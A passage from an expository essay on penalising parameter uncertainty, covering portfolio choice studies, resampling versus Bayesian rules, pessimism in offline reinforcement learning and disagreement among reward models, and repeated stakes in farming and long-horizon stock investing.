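In *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, Kan and Zhou (2005) calculated exactly how much such errors reduce a portfolio's value to an investor. Their investor divides wealth between cash and N risky assets with normally distributed returns, and values a portfolio at its mean return above cash minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ is ordinary risk aversion. An investor who knew the true means and covariances would get θ²/(2γ), where θ is the assets' highest attainable Sharpe ratio (mean return above cash divided by standard deviation).

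Suppose the investor knows the covariances but has to estimate the means from T months of returns, and holds c times the plug-in portfolio. Averaged over all the histories the investor might have seen, the result in units of 1/(2γ) is

2cθ² − c²(θ² + N/T)

A portfolio's score is the return on its holdings minus a deduction for their variance. Errors in the estimated means cancel out in the average return but not in the variance, because a position that is too large adds more risk than one that is too small by the same amount removes. Each asset therefore adds 1/T to the deduction.

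The table uses 10 assets, 120 months and a squared monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.04, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.2 monthly, or about 0.7 annually.

| Rule | Multiple of plug-in holdings | Average result, in units of 1/(2γ) | Per cent a month at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True means known | does not apply | 0.040 | 0.67 |
| Plug-in | 1 | −0.043 | −0.72 |
| Bayes with a diffuse prior | 0.992 | −0.042 | −0.70 |
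| Best multiple | 0.324 | 0.013 | 0.22 |
| Cash only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plug-in investor would do better in cash. On average, this investor expects a result of 0.123 but falls short of it by 0.167. Half of the shortfall comes from overestimating what the assets can offer, and half from holding the wrong amounts of them.

A diffuse prior, which treats every possible mean return as equally plausible, hardly helps. The posterior means equal the raw estimates, and parameter uncertainty raises the predictive variance by only 1/120. The Bayesian investor therefore cuts holdings by less than 1%, although the best cut is 68%.

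A larger variance penalty would achieve that cut. Holding 0.324 times the plug-in portfolio is the same as plugging in the estimates with a risk aversion of 3.08γ. If the investor leaves the penalty on noise unchanged and raises only the penalty on parameter variance, its coefficient has to be N/θ² times γ, which is 250γ here, or 750 for an investor with a γ of 3. This coefficient doesn't depend on the number of months of data, so a fixed penalty on parameter variance gives the best scaling at every sample size. But its size depends on the number of assets and how good they are, not on how much the investor dislikes unknown odds.

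A suitable informative prior gives practically the same holdings. Suppose the investor's prior for the mean returns is centred on zero, with a covariance matrix 0.004 times that of the monthly returns. For an asset with a monthly volatility of 5%, the true average return above cash is then probably within about 0.3 percentage points of zero. A Bayesian investor with this prior holds 0.32 times the plug-in portfolio and needs no extra penalty. A more pessimistic prior reproduced the grower's penalty, but it wouldn't work here, because an investor who can bet against an asset doesn't become more cautious by expecting it to do badly.

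So the gain from −0.043 to 0.013 is an improvement over the plug-in rule and a diffuse prior, but not over a well-specified Bayesian. If the investor with the informative prior also raised risk aversion to 3.08γ, holdings would fall to about a tenth of the plug-in portfolio's, and the average result would drop from 0.013 to 0.007.

In this example, too much caution does less harm than too little. Any multiple between 0 and 0.65 beats cash, and an investor who scales down too far forgoes at most the available gain of 0.013. This asymmetry makes a penalty look good in many portfolio studies. It depends on two conditions: the investor can hold cash, and the raw estimates are so noisy that acting on them in full is worse than ignoring them.

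### When the right scale is unknown

Investors can't calculate the best multiple exactly because it depends on the true Sharpe ratio, which they don't know. In practice, they also have to estimate the covariances. In the ten-asset example, this lowers the plug-in result from −0.043 to −0.079, and the investor needs 296 months of data before the plug-in portfolio beats cash. With 25 assets and 60 months of data, errors in the means alone reduce utility by about ten times the amount available. All the errors together reduce it by 66 times that amount, because errors in the covariances magnify those in the means.

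Kan and Zhou simulated returns to compare rules that an investor could actually use. The simulations used the historical means and covariances of two sets of American share portfolios, one with 10 portfolios grouped by company size and the other with 25 grouped by size and by the ratio of book value to market value. The table gives average results in per cent a month for an investor with a γ of 3.

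| Rule | 10 assets, 120 months | 10 assets, 480 months | 25 assets, 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters known | 0.419 | 0.419 | 1.977 |
| Plug-in | −1.531 | 0.034 | −6.537 |
| Bayes with a diffuse prior | −1.130 | 0.055 | −2.955 |
| Multi-prior | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.071 |
| Scale estimated from the data | −0.007 | 0.194 | 0.415 |
| Jorion's shrinkage | −0.220 | 0.203 | −0.201 |
| Estimated three-fund | −0.053 | 0.206 | 0.600 |

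The multi-prior rule comes from Lorenzo Garlappi, Raman Uppal and Tan Wang, who applied maxmin expected utility to portfolios. Their investor considers every set of mean returns within a certain statistical distance of the estimates and prepares for the worst of them. For any portfolio, the worst case is the estimated mean minus a multiple of the portfolio's standard deviation, so this is a lower-confidence-bound rule. If the estimated squared Sharpe ratio is S, the investor holds

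1 − √(ε/S)

times the plug-in portfolio when S is above ε, and only cash otherwise. The limit ε sets the size of the set.

Kan and Zhou chose ε so that an investor facing worthless assets would stay in cash 99% of the time. With 10 assets and 120 months of data, an investor following the rule buys nothing unless the estimated Sharpe ratio is above about 0.48 a month, three times the true figure in the simulation. The rule avoids the disastrous results of the plug-in approach mainly by staying out of the market. With 10 assets and 60 months of data, it did best of all the usable rules but still lost 0.001%. With more data, rules that estimate the right scale did much better. Kan and Zhou say this is no criticism of the rule on its own terms, since Garlappi and colleagues didn't design it to maximise average utility.

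The three-fund rule combines cash, the plug-in portfolio and the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. It has the same effect as pulling every asset's estimated return towards a common average before optimising, which is also the idea behind Philippe Jorion's 1986 rule. A variance penalty can't do this. When every asset has the same number of months of data, parameter variance is proportional to total variance, so a penalty on either one changes the scale of the plug-in portfolio but not its composition. With 10 assets and 120 months of data, an investor who knew the best scale for the plug-in portfolio would get 0.088% a month, while one who knew the best three-fund mix would get 0.168%.

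Kan and Zhou also proved that diffuse-prior Bayes beats the plug-in rule whatever the true parameters are, but that holding a certain smaller multiple of the same portfolio always beats diffuse-prior Bayes. The theorem that Bayesian rules are admissible doesn't apply here because it requires a proper prior. Kan and Zhou accepted that a Bayesian with a good informative prior could do far better than the plug-in rules, but they left such priors for later research because it isn't clear how an investor should choose one.

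### Resampling against Bayes

The best-known contest in this field involved portfolio resampling, a method patented by Richard and Robert Michaud that has no variance penalty beyond ordinary risk aversion. In the simplest version, the investor estimates the means and covariances, uses them to simulate many alternative histories, finds the best portfolio for each and averages the holdings. Harvey and Liechty, in *Parameter Uncertainty in Asset Allocation*, note that this approach "maximizes and then averages instead of maximizing an average".

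*Resampled Frontiers vs Diffuse Bayes* (Markowitz and Usmen, 2003) compared portfolio resampling with a Bayesian approach that used a diffuse prior. A simulated referee drew up ten "truths" about the returns on eight asset classes, then generated 100 histories from each. Two simulated players, one using each method, saw only the histories and chose portfolios, which the referee scored by the utility they would provide under the true returns. Markowitz and Usmen expected the Bayesian to win, but the resampler did better on average. Frahm (2014), in *A Theoretical Foundation of Portfolio Resampling*, reports that they called the results "something of a crisis for the theoretical foundations of portfolio theory".

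Resampling gives steadier and more diversified portfolios, but it is not a variance penalty. In the ten-asset example with known covariances, the best holdings are linear in the estimated means. The means of the simulated histories scatter evenly around those estimates. Averaging the holdings therefore gives the plug-in portfolio again, with the same result of −0.043, whereas a larger variance penalty would have reduced every holding.

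Resampling changes the holdings when the investor faces limits, such as a ban on borrowing and short selling. Suppose an investor with a γ of 3 has 120 months of data on a fund with a monthly volatility of 6%. If the fund's estimated return is the same as that of cash, the best holding is zero. But the fund looks better than cash in half the simulated histories, so the average holding is about 20% of wealth. If the best holding is exactly 100%, resampling reduces it to about 80%. A variance penalty would also reduce the 100% holding, but it would never make the investor buy a fund with no estimated advantage over cash.

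Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2008), in *Bayes vs. Resampling*, repeated the experiment. They argued that Markowitz and Usmen had handicapped the Bayesian player with an algorithm that only roughly approximated the predictive distribution, and replaced it with a more standard one. The results differed sharply from the original. Frahm describes them as a win for Bayes. Michaud and Michaud (2008), in *Defense of Markowitz-Usmen*, describe them as roughly a tie, and point out that resampling had won all 30 tests in the original. They also object that Harvey and colleagues used a less efficient version of resampling with only 500 simulations, compared with 25,000 for the Bayesian estimates. The Michauds have a commercial interest in resampling, but the objection is reasonable. At least part of each result depended on how well the researchers had implemented the two methods.

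Harvey and colleagues added a second game, which they consider more relevant to the average investor, and the Bayesian always won it. This game scores each portfolio on returns drawn from the Bayesian predictive distribution for the given history, not from the referee's true distribution. The Michauds call this self-referential, and they are right that it can't show which method handles estimation error better, because the score is posterior expected utility, which the Bayesian player maximises by definition.

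The Bayesian may have lost Markowitz and Usmen's original game mainly because of the diffuse prior. Such a prior gives as much weight to an average return of 50% a month as to one of 0.5%, so no realistic set of ten true distributions could look like a sample from it. Scherer (2006), in *A note on the out-of-sample performance of resampled efficiency*, reversed their result and concluded that for every true distribution, some prior will beat resampling, and that for every prior, resampling will win under some distribution.

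Scherer's point is logically sound, but some priors are riskier than others. Suppose an investor in the ten-asset example has an informative prior and scales the holdings to suit a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 a month. This investor does better than one with a diffuse prior if the true ratio is below 0.4, twice the assumed value, and worse if it is above. A ratio of 0.4 a month is about 1.4 a year, which few investors would expect from ordinary assets.

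Frahm offers a theoretical reason for resampling's success. He proves that any risk-averse trader whose holdings vary randomly, with no connection to later returns, would do better by always holding the average of those portfolios. For example, someone who puts all their money in a fund at random half the time earns the same average return as someone who always keeps half their money in it, but with about twice the variance. Frahm calls these traders noise traders, and argues that most simulations turn investors into noise traders because each month's return is independent of the past. A trader with predictive skill should not average, because that discards useful signals.

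The theorem concerns the average over all the histories a trader might have seen, but a resampler can only simulate from the one history available. In the ten-asset example, averaging the plug-in portfolio over all possible histories gives exactly the right portfolio, which yields 0.040, while resampling from a single history still yields −0.043. Frahm's proof shows why averaging helps in principle, but not that the patented procedure achieves that benefit.

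Tests on real returns have not settled the dispute. Frahm's survey includes a 2001 study in which resampling did slightly, but not significantly, better than ordinary optimisation. It also includes a 2007 study in which shrinking the covariance matrix consistently beat resampling on American shares. Historical tests have little power to separate good methods. If one strategy beats another by an average of 0.1 points a month, and the monthly gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference takes 1,600 months, or 133 years, to reach two standard errors.

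### Penalising unreliable performance

Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan (2022), in *The Risk of Out-of-Sample Portfolio Performance*, penalise a different kind of spread. An estimated portfolio provides more or less utility depending on which history the investor happened to see. They score a method of building portfolios, rather than a single portfolio, as

average utility across histories − k × standard deviation of utility across histories

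Utility already includes the usual deduction for the variance of returns. With many assets and a long history, the score is close to a low percentile of the method's performance, roughly the 2nd when k = 2. *The Risk of Expected Utility Under Parameter Uncertainty* (*Management Science*, 2024) is the final version of this work.

They apply the score to mixtures of two estimated portfolios: the mean-variance portfolio, which maximises mean minus γ/2 times variance, and the minimum-variance portfolio, which only minimises variance. The investor can't hold cash. With 25 share portfolios, 120 months of data and a γ of 3, utility from the mean-variance portfolio has a standard deviation of 3.34 points a month across histories, 29 times that of the minimum-variance portfolio. If an investor estimates both portfolios from the same months of data, utility from the mean-variance portfolio varies less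 only after about 13,340 months, more than 1,000 years.

Even the mixture with the highest average utility gives the mean-variance portfolio a weight of just 15% in this case. The robust mixture, with k = 2, gives it less. Its standard deviation of utility is 21% lower than the first mixture's, and its average is 5% lower. This trade-off is favourable because average utility, like mean profit in the production problem, is nearly flat around its maximum.

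Those percentages assume that the investor knows the ideal mixture, but in practice the investor has to estimate it. The penalty also helped in simulations with estimated mixtures and returns that were not normally distributed, where the robust mixture had higher average utility than the mixture designed to maximise average utility. This is some of the best evidence that a penalty can raise average performance. A likely explanation is that the second mixture is a plug-in rule, in which the investor treats an estimated mixture as if it were the ideal one. When the estimate puts too much weight on the mean-variance portfolio, the loss can be large, so putting less weight on that portfolio raises utility on average.

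Lassance and colleagues also ran their method on six sets of historical monthly returns, re-estimating from the previous 120 months each time. They measured performance by the certainty equivalent after deducting trading costs.

| Rule used for comparison | Median improvement from the robust mixture |
|---|---|
| Mixture chosen for average utility alone | 79% |
| Minimum-variance portfolio | 50% |
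| Timing by reward and risk | 100% |
| Mean-variance portfolio | 151% |
| Equal weights | 179% |

The robust mixture's performance was also steadier from one three-year period to the next. Percentages can exaggerate differences when the certainty equivalents they are based on are small. An earlier draft, *A Robust Approach to Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan, 2021), used seven datasets, one of them made up of individual shares. The robust mixture had a higher certainty equivalent than equal weights, timing and the minimum-variance portfolio in six of the seven. None of these alternatives is a Bayesian rule with a well-chosen informative prior, so the results provide little evidence about whether the penalty would improve on one.

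The researchers also connect their method to the argument from ambiguity, showing that an investor in Garlappi and colleagues' model who is more doubtful about mean returns also moves towards the minimum-variance portfolio. The researchers' theory lets an investor choose how far to move based on performance rather than taste, although the investor still has to choose k.

Lassance and colleagues also warn against strategies that look best on past data. Some combinations of assets appear to offer high returns with very little risk, like the trade between the two similar funds. They prove that the more of these opportunities a sample seems to contain, the more the resulting portfolio's true utility tends to vary around its average.

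### Equal weights and recent tests

*1/N* (2006), by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, compared fourteen models of portfolio choice with the simplest alternative, which ignores the data and puts the same amount into every available asset. Many of the models were designed to reduce the effects of estimation error, but none was consistently better than equal weights across seven historical datasets.

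The ten-asset calculation shows how equal weights can do so well. The best multiple of the plug-in portfolio achieves 32% of the maximum possible utility. An equally weighted portfolio of the right overall size does better if its squared Sharpe ratio is more than 32% of the maximum. Its Sharpe ratio therefore only has to exceed 0.114 a month, which is 57% of the maximum of 0.2. Equal weights amount to a very strong prior that the assets are equally attractive, and for many groups of assets this seems closer to the truth than a diffuse prior.

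Investors can also mix an estimated portfolio with equal weights. *Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (2026) cites work by Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou showing that this captures much of the benefit of allowing for estimation error. It also cites a 2003 result by Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma that a limit on holdings can act as shrinkage. Such limits complicate comparisons between penalties, because an investor who can't bet against assets already avoids the most extreme positions and a penalty has less to correct.

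Recent tests still favour shrinkage over the plug-in rule. In *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026), a method that shrinks the covariance matrix with two adjustable settings outperformed the other models tested. The paper also cites Scherer's argument that robust optimisation often behaves like shrinking the estimates, and sometimes does worse on new data.

*Robust enhanced index tracking portfolio selection under distributional uncertainty* (2026) compares robust portfolios, which are built to withstand the worst distribution in a set. Portfolios that minimised a mixture of average loss and downside risk had higher Sharpe ratios and significantly higher average returns on new data than portfolios that minimised downside risk alone. Even a poorly estimated mean can therefore be worth using, as it was in Kan and Zhou's three-fund rule. Because the paper compares only robust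 portfolios, it doesn't test robust choices against Bayesian ones.

Buehler and colleagues come closer to testing a penalty against expected utility. They start with a set of candidate models and a probability for each. One approach is to average the models into a single predictive distribution and optimise for that. The second is to evaluate each portfolio under every model separately, then apply a further risk measure to the spread of the results, as in the smooth model of ambiguity aversion. The second approach did better and was more robust in calculations, simulations and tests on real data. Generating the candidate models by repeatedly estimating from subsets of the data gave results comparable to those of more elaborate Bayesian methods.

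According to the orthodox proof, the extra risk measure can raise average utility only if the model probabilities are wrong or the investor optimises imperfectly. The probabilities could easily be wrong for the share with 90 days of data. With a diffuse prior, averaging the models reduces an investor's holding for the next day by only 1%. An investor thirty times as averse to model uncertainty as to ordinary risk would reduce it by 25%.

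An informative prior would have a much larger effect. Suppose the investor believes that shares like this one have expected returns above cash averaging 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the estimate from the 90 days of data is 20%, the posterior mean is only 6.3%, and the holding falls by more than two-thirds. If the estimate is −20%, the posterior mean is still 5.4%, so the investor buys the share, whereas an investor who relies on the raw estimate and a penalty would bet against it.

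## Learning from a fixed dataset, with and without a chance to adapt

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for acting in each situation) from recorded situations, actions and rewards, and it can't run trials of its own before the policy goes into use. The records show only the results of the actions that were taken. A hospital's records, for example, show only how patients fared under the treatments its doctors chose, whereas an investor's price records cover every asset, including those the investor never held.

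Many methods first fit a group of models, called an ensemble, to the records. Each model predicts the reward and the next situation after any action, and the program practises inside these simulations. To discourage actions that the records hardly cover, researchers often replace each simulated reward with

predicted reward − k × disagreement among the models

where disagreement is usually the standard deviation of the models' predictions. This is a lower-confidence-bound rule applied at every step, with disagreement standing in for parameter uncertainty. An early method of this type, MOPO, deducted an uncertainty penalty from simulated rewards in 2020.

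Without some such restraint, training tends to favour actions that the models mistakenly rate too highly. This is the optimizer's curse, but the error accumulates over many steps, because an action's estimated value includes that of the best-looking action that could follow. If picking the best-looking action overstates its value by 0.5 each time, and rewards lose 1% of their weight with each step into the future, the total overstatement grows to about 50.

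### When the prior is right

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, study a one-step version of the problem. A website sees some facts about a user, chooses one of many products to advertise, and records whether the user clicks. They average regret over problems drawn from the prior and over the datasets those problems could produce. They prove that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean reward minimises this average, so pessimism can't beat it. Their proof applies the standard argument for expected-value maximisation to each user as well as each dataset.

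Their analysis also explains why the penalty has nothing to correct. The average regret is at most the sum of two averages:

(true value of the best action − its estimate) + (estimate of the chosen action − its true value)

The second bracket is the disappointment from the optimizer's curse, and it averages to zero when the prior is right. The remaining term depends on the posterior uncertainty about the best action, so regret can still be large when the records contain little information about that action.

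The simulation in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* agrees with the proof, and a small calculation gives an idea of how much a penalty can cost. Suppose two options have independent true values drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each recorded result has a noise variance of 1. Let d be the difference between the two posterior standard deviations, and let s be the standard deviation, before the data arrive, of the difference between the two posterior means. Someone who deducts k posterior standard deviations from each option can expect a payoff of

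(s/√(2π)) × exp(−k²d²/(2s²))

The table uses k = 1.645, which ranks options by the fifth percentile of their true value.

| Recorded results for the two options | Expected payoff without penalty | With penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0% |
| 1 and 9 | 0.472 | 0.407 | 14% |
| 0 and 9 | 0.378 | 0.187 | 50% |

For a single, final choice, the variance penalty does not reduce the payoff when the dataset covers both options equally, but it halves the payoff when the dataset omits one. The loss comes entirely from rejecting options that had the higher posterior mean.

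Aouali and colleagues mention work by Hong and colleagues that uses pessimism with a fixed dataset. The orthodox proof also applies to that case, so the reason to use pessimism there must be to get a bound on regret that holds with high probability.

A better prior can provide some of the benefit that people expect from a variance penalty. Suppose each product's value is the sum of a category effect with variance 3 and an effect of its own with variance 1. For a product with no records, the standard deviation is 2 if the analyst treats it in isolation, but falls to about 1 once data on other products give a precise estimate of the category effect. Its posterior mean also moves up or down towards the category's average. Aouali and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 records and found that the advantage of sharing information between actions grew as they raised the number of actions from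 10 to 100,000. Sharing information also helped in a test based on film ratings, where they had to learn the categories from data. These experiments compare priors and don't test the penalty.

### An option missing from the records

The loss can be much greater if the program will see the results of its actions once it is in use. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated choice between two slot machines, or "arms". The training data come only from the first arm, which wins half the time. After training, the program plays 100 rounds.

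The fitted models' predictions differed roughly ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a large enough penalty, the program therefore played the first arm in every round, however good the second was. The researchers also trained a program without a penalty to maximise its average winnings across the models, and let its choices depend on the results so far. It tried the second arm briefly and then settled on whichever seemed better. This program won slightly less than the penalised one when the second arm was worse, and far more when the second arm was better.

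Suppose every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the second arm. A simpler plan is to try that arm ten times, then stay with the arm that has the higher posterior mean. Compared with never trying the second arm, this plan loses about 3 wins over 100 rounds if that arm's true win rate is 0.3, and gains about 17 if it is 0.7. The next table averages over all possible rates for the second arm, for different win rates of the first.

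| Known win rate of the first arm | Wins lost by never trying the second: one round | 100 rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

When the first arm's known rate is 0.6, it has the higher posterior mean, so anyone who plays a single round should choose it. Over 100 rounds, ten trials of the second arm are worthwhile because they may reveal that it is better. A variance penalty deducts for the uncertainty that makes those trials valuable, much as it led the bettor in the urn example to pay to avoid free information. When the known rate is 0.9, ten trials would lose about four more wins than they gained, so a player without a penalty would skip them too.

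A penalty therefore does the most harm when the records miss good options and the player will get feedback, and the least when the choice is final and the records already cover a good option. The number of rounds doesn't matter by itself. A player who never sees the results has to pick one arm for all 100 rounds, and the calculation is the same as for one round.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues then built a method called NEUBAY for tasks with many steps, mostly the control of simulated robots. Removing the penalty brought back the problem of inflated values, and they found that longer simulations reduced it. After simulating H steps, the program estimates an action's value as

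H discounted simulated rewards + γ^H × estimated value of the situation reached

where γ is the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The last term is the one most prone to overestimation. With γ at 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256.

Errors compound in long simulations because each prediction starts from the previous one. NEUBAY uses 100 models and rescales signals inside each network to keep its predictions within bounds. It also ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. This limits how far the program relies on its models without deducting anything from the reward.

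These choices strongly affect benchmark scores, which run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. On 12 datasets of walking and running robots, the average score was 80.1. It fell to 65.9 with five models, and to 22.5 when the researchers ended simulations at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the records exceed. Much of the case for dropping the penalty depends on these other safeguards.

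Overall, NEUBAY didn't beat the best penalised methods. It scored 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the strongest rival on the same 12 datasets and 70.3 for MOPO. On nine more robot datasets with narrower coverage, it averaged 64.7 against 73.3. It was also behind the best model-based rival on robotic-hand tasks (21.1 against 28.1) and far behind on mazes (28.8 against 64.9). However, it set a new best average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

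| Records | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The weak results in the last group fit the argument about coverage. These records come from reasonably good behaviour with little variety, so a program that stays close to them does fairly well, while one that strays has few records to guide it. Ni and colleagues suggest that poor modelling of uncertainty may also contribute.

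Methods differ in many ways besides the penalty, so adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself is a more direct test than comparing methods. In this table, k multiplies disagreement, measured relative to its average in the dataset. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored nothing.

| Tasks | k = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 robot datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
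| 9 robot datasets, narrower coverage | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| 3 robotic-hand tasks | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| 4 mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties make almost no difference in the first row, and large ones do harm in every row. Heavy penalties also made results significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets, as the slot-machine example would suggest. But there were some large gains that the averages don't show. The right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one medium-quality dataset for a hopping robot, and from 24.5 to 48.2 on another dataset for the same robot, recorded from random behaviour.

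The test somewhat favours having no penalty, because the researchers chose the other settings to suit the unpenalised version and kept them when they added the penalty. They chose those settings by trying policies in the real task. This is normal in the field, and their rivals did it too, but someone who has only the records can't do it. Choosing k poses the same difficulty, since each of the large gains needed a different value.

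Ni and colleagues also trained a version that is given only the current situation and so can't learn from earlier results. It averaged 75.8 on the first 12 datasets, compared with 80.1 for the version with memory. On the nine narrower datasets it did slightly better, with 66.8 against 64.7. In the mazes it scored 1.3, against 43.2 with memory. Adapting after training is therefore essential on some tasks, but it explains only a small part of NEUBAY's success with walking and running robots. The slot-machine argument for dropping the penalty applies fully only where later results give the program information it needs.

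### Keeping pessimism or dropping it

Two further methods from 2026, with the same lead author, treat pessimism in opposite ways. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce PSPO, which they describe as free of pessimism. It runs simulations with models drawn from an ensemble of ten, giving more weight to those whose predictions fit the program's current value estimates, and applies no penalty when the models disagree.

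PSPO does, however, deduct for departing from the behaviour in the records. The deduction is a multiple α of the relative entropy between the new policy and the old one, and it leads to the rule

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(estimated value/α)

An action that the old policy never took keeps a probability of zero. If applied exactly to the two slot machines, this rule would never try the second arm, just as with a heavy penalty. PSPO drops one kind of caution but keeps another, the tie to past behaviour. When its designers removed that tie, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 5% to 79%.

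Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, keep pessimism in a method called PhyB. For each action, PhyB takes ten models and keeps the five that predict the lowest future value. It then weights each in proportion to exp(−value/0.33). If two models predict values of 1 and 2, the first gets about twenty times the weight of the second. The entropy-limited adversary in the robustness argument used the same exponential weighting.

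Both methods were tested on the same 18 datasets, which cover three simulated robots and six kinds of record. "Medium" records come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" records were stored during training.

| Records | PSPO | PhyB |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| Medium | 97.2 | 93.1 |
| Medium-replay | 95.1 | 90.3 |
| Full-replay | 105.1 | 102.9 |
| Medium-expert | 112.9 | 112.8 |
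| Expert | 106.6 | 116.3 |
| All | 91.2 | 91.0 |

The overall averages are nearly equal. PhyB's clearest lead is on expert records, where staying close to the data is safest, and PSPO does better on medium and medium-replay records. PhyB's own tests suggest that pessimism is not the reason for its lead. Raising the 0.33 to 1, which makes the weights more even and the method less pessimistic, improved the expert scores for all three robots by 1% to 5%. On medium-expert records, keeping eight of the ten models instead of four raised scores by 4% to 16%.

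PhyB's designers conclude that lower-quality records call for more pessimism, whereas Ni and colleagues found that heavy penalties usually hurt performance on such records. The evidence for the first claim is weak. On random records, lowering the 0.33 to 0.2 changed the three robots' scores by about +3%, 0% and −5%, each averaged over only four training runs. Both findings could also be right, because PhyB's policies respond only to the current situation and so can't test a doubtful action and learn from the result. Poor records make exploration valuable for a program that can adapt, but for one that can't, they mainly make the models less reliable.

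### Disagreement among reward models

The same issues arise when developers tune a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate each answer. Tuning raises the predicted rating, but some of the increase may come from the reward model's mistakes. Developers can guard against this by training several reward models and subtracting a multiple of their disagreement from the predicted rating.

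Suppose three reward models each give one answer a 7, and give another 12, 6 and 6. The second has the higher average, 8, but its scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so deducting one standard deviation puts the first answer ahead. This is sensible if the 12 is a mistake. But if all three models learned to overrate long answers, a padded answer might get 9 from each of them and incur no deduction. The penalty can't detect an error that every model shares, just as it couldn't detect the effect of a single season on the grower's trials. Limiting how far tuning moves the language model from its original behaviour, as PSPO does with its policies, gives some protection against shared errors but also rules out some good answers.

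Whether to penalise the disagreement also depends on whether the developer can still collect ratings. If so, the answer with scores of 12, 6 and 6 is worth showing to raters, because their ratings would help settle which score is right. A penalty at that stage steers tuning away from the answers the developer would learn most from. Once the ratings have stopped and the developer has to choose a final version, the developer can no longer learn from doubtful answers and so loses less by penalising them.

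## Repeated, compounding and one-sided stakes

Growers rarely plant a single plot. If variety A goes on T plots, weather and soil affect each plot differently, but the variety's true average is the same on all of them. The variance of the total profit is

T × noise variance + T² × parameter variance

The second term grows with T² because an error in the estimated average repeats on every plot, whereas good and bad luck partly cancel across plots. With a noise variance of 64 and a parameter variance of 36, uncertainty about the true average accounts for 36% of the total variance on one plot and 85% on ten (3,600 out of 4,240).

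### One unknown, many plots

Repetition can reverse the ranking of two varieties even for a grower with no special dislike of unknown odds. Variety A has less total variance than B on one or two plots, but more on three or more. If the grower must plant the same variety on every plot and has exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.03, A has the higher certainty equivalent for up to six plots, and B for seven or more.

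Per plot, the certainty equivalent is

mean − (r/2) × (noise variance + T × parameter variance)

where r is ordinary risk aversion. A grower who scores the varieties one plot at a time should therefore penalise parameter variance T times as heavily as noise. For a single plot, the grower needed an aversion to parameter uncertainty nearly seven times the aversion to noise before B came out ahead, and committing seven plots has the same effect. As with the owner of 100 buildings, ordinary risk aversion is enough to justify this. The heavier penalty applies only to commitments, though. A grower who plants one plot a year can switch after a few bad harvests.

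Ten untested varieties with independent priors, planted on one plot each, have a total variance of 1,000, compared with 4,240 for ten plots of variety A. With r at 0.03, the deduction from an expected profit of £10,000 is £1,500 instead of £6,360. With 100 such varieties, the chance that the average profit per plot will fall below £800 is 2%, compared with 37% for 100 plots of variety A. An organisation that makes many small, unrelated decisions therefore has little reason to penalise the parameter variance of each one heavily.

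But both the projects and the errors have to be unrelated. Suppose 9 of the 36 units of parameter variance come from doubt about the grower's prior mean, which affects every new variety. The average profit across 100 varieties then has a variance of 9.9. The shared doubt accounts for 91% of that variance, so adding more varieties would hardly reduce it.

### Shares over thirty years

Someone saving for retirement in shares repeats the same bet every year, because the uncertain average return carries over from one year to the next. *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Pástor and Stambaugh, 2009; final version 2012) used American returns from 1802 to 2007 to challenge financial advisers' frequent claim that shares are safer over long periods because bad years tend to precede better ones.

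The simplest calculation assumes that each year's return is independent of the others. With 206 years of data, the variance of the estimated average is the yearly variance divided by 206. The predictive variance per year over k years is therefore the yearly variance times 1 + k/206. At 50 years, this is 24% higher than if the average were known exactly.

Their full model lets the expected return drift over time and treats dividend yields and interest rates as imperfect guides to it. The predictive variance then has five parts:

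- ordinary yearly noise
- mean reversion, the tendency of bad years to precede better ones, which reduces the variance
- uncertainty about future expected returns
- uncertainty about the current expected return
- uncertainty about the model's parameters

At 30 years, mean reversion removes more variance than the total that remains, but the other components add more than it removes. Variance per year is about 45% higher at 30 years than at one year, and about 80% higher at 50 years. Under the alternative priors that Pástor and Stambaugh tried, the increase at 50 years ranged from 45% to 96%.

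An investor with their posterior would still think it 76% likely that the true variance per year, for someone who knew the parameters, is lower over 30 years than over one. The other 24% includes some very high variances, which raise the average, and the investor must also allow for not knowing the expected return.

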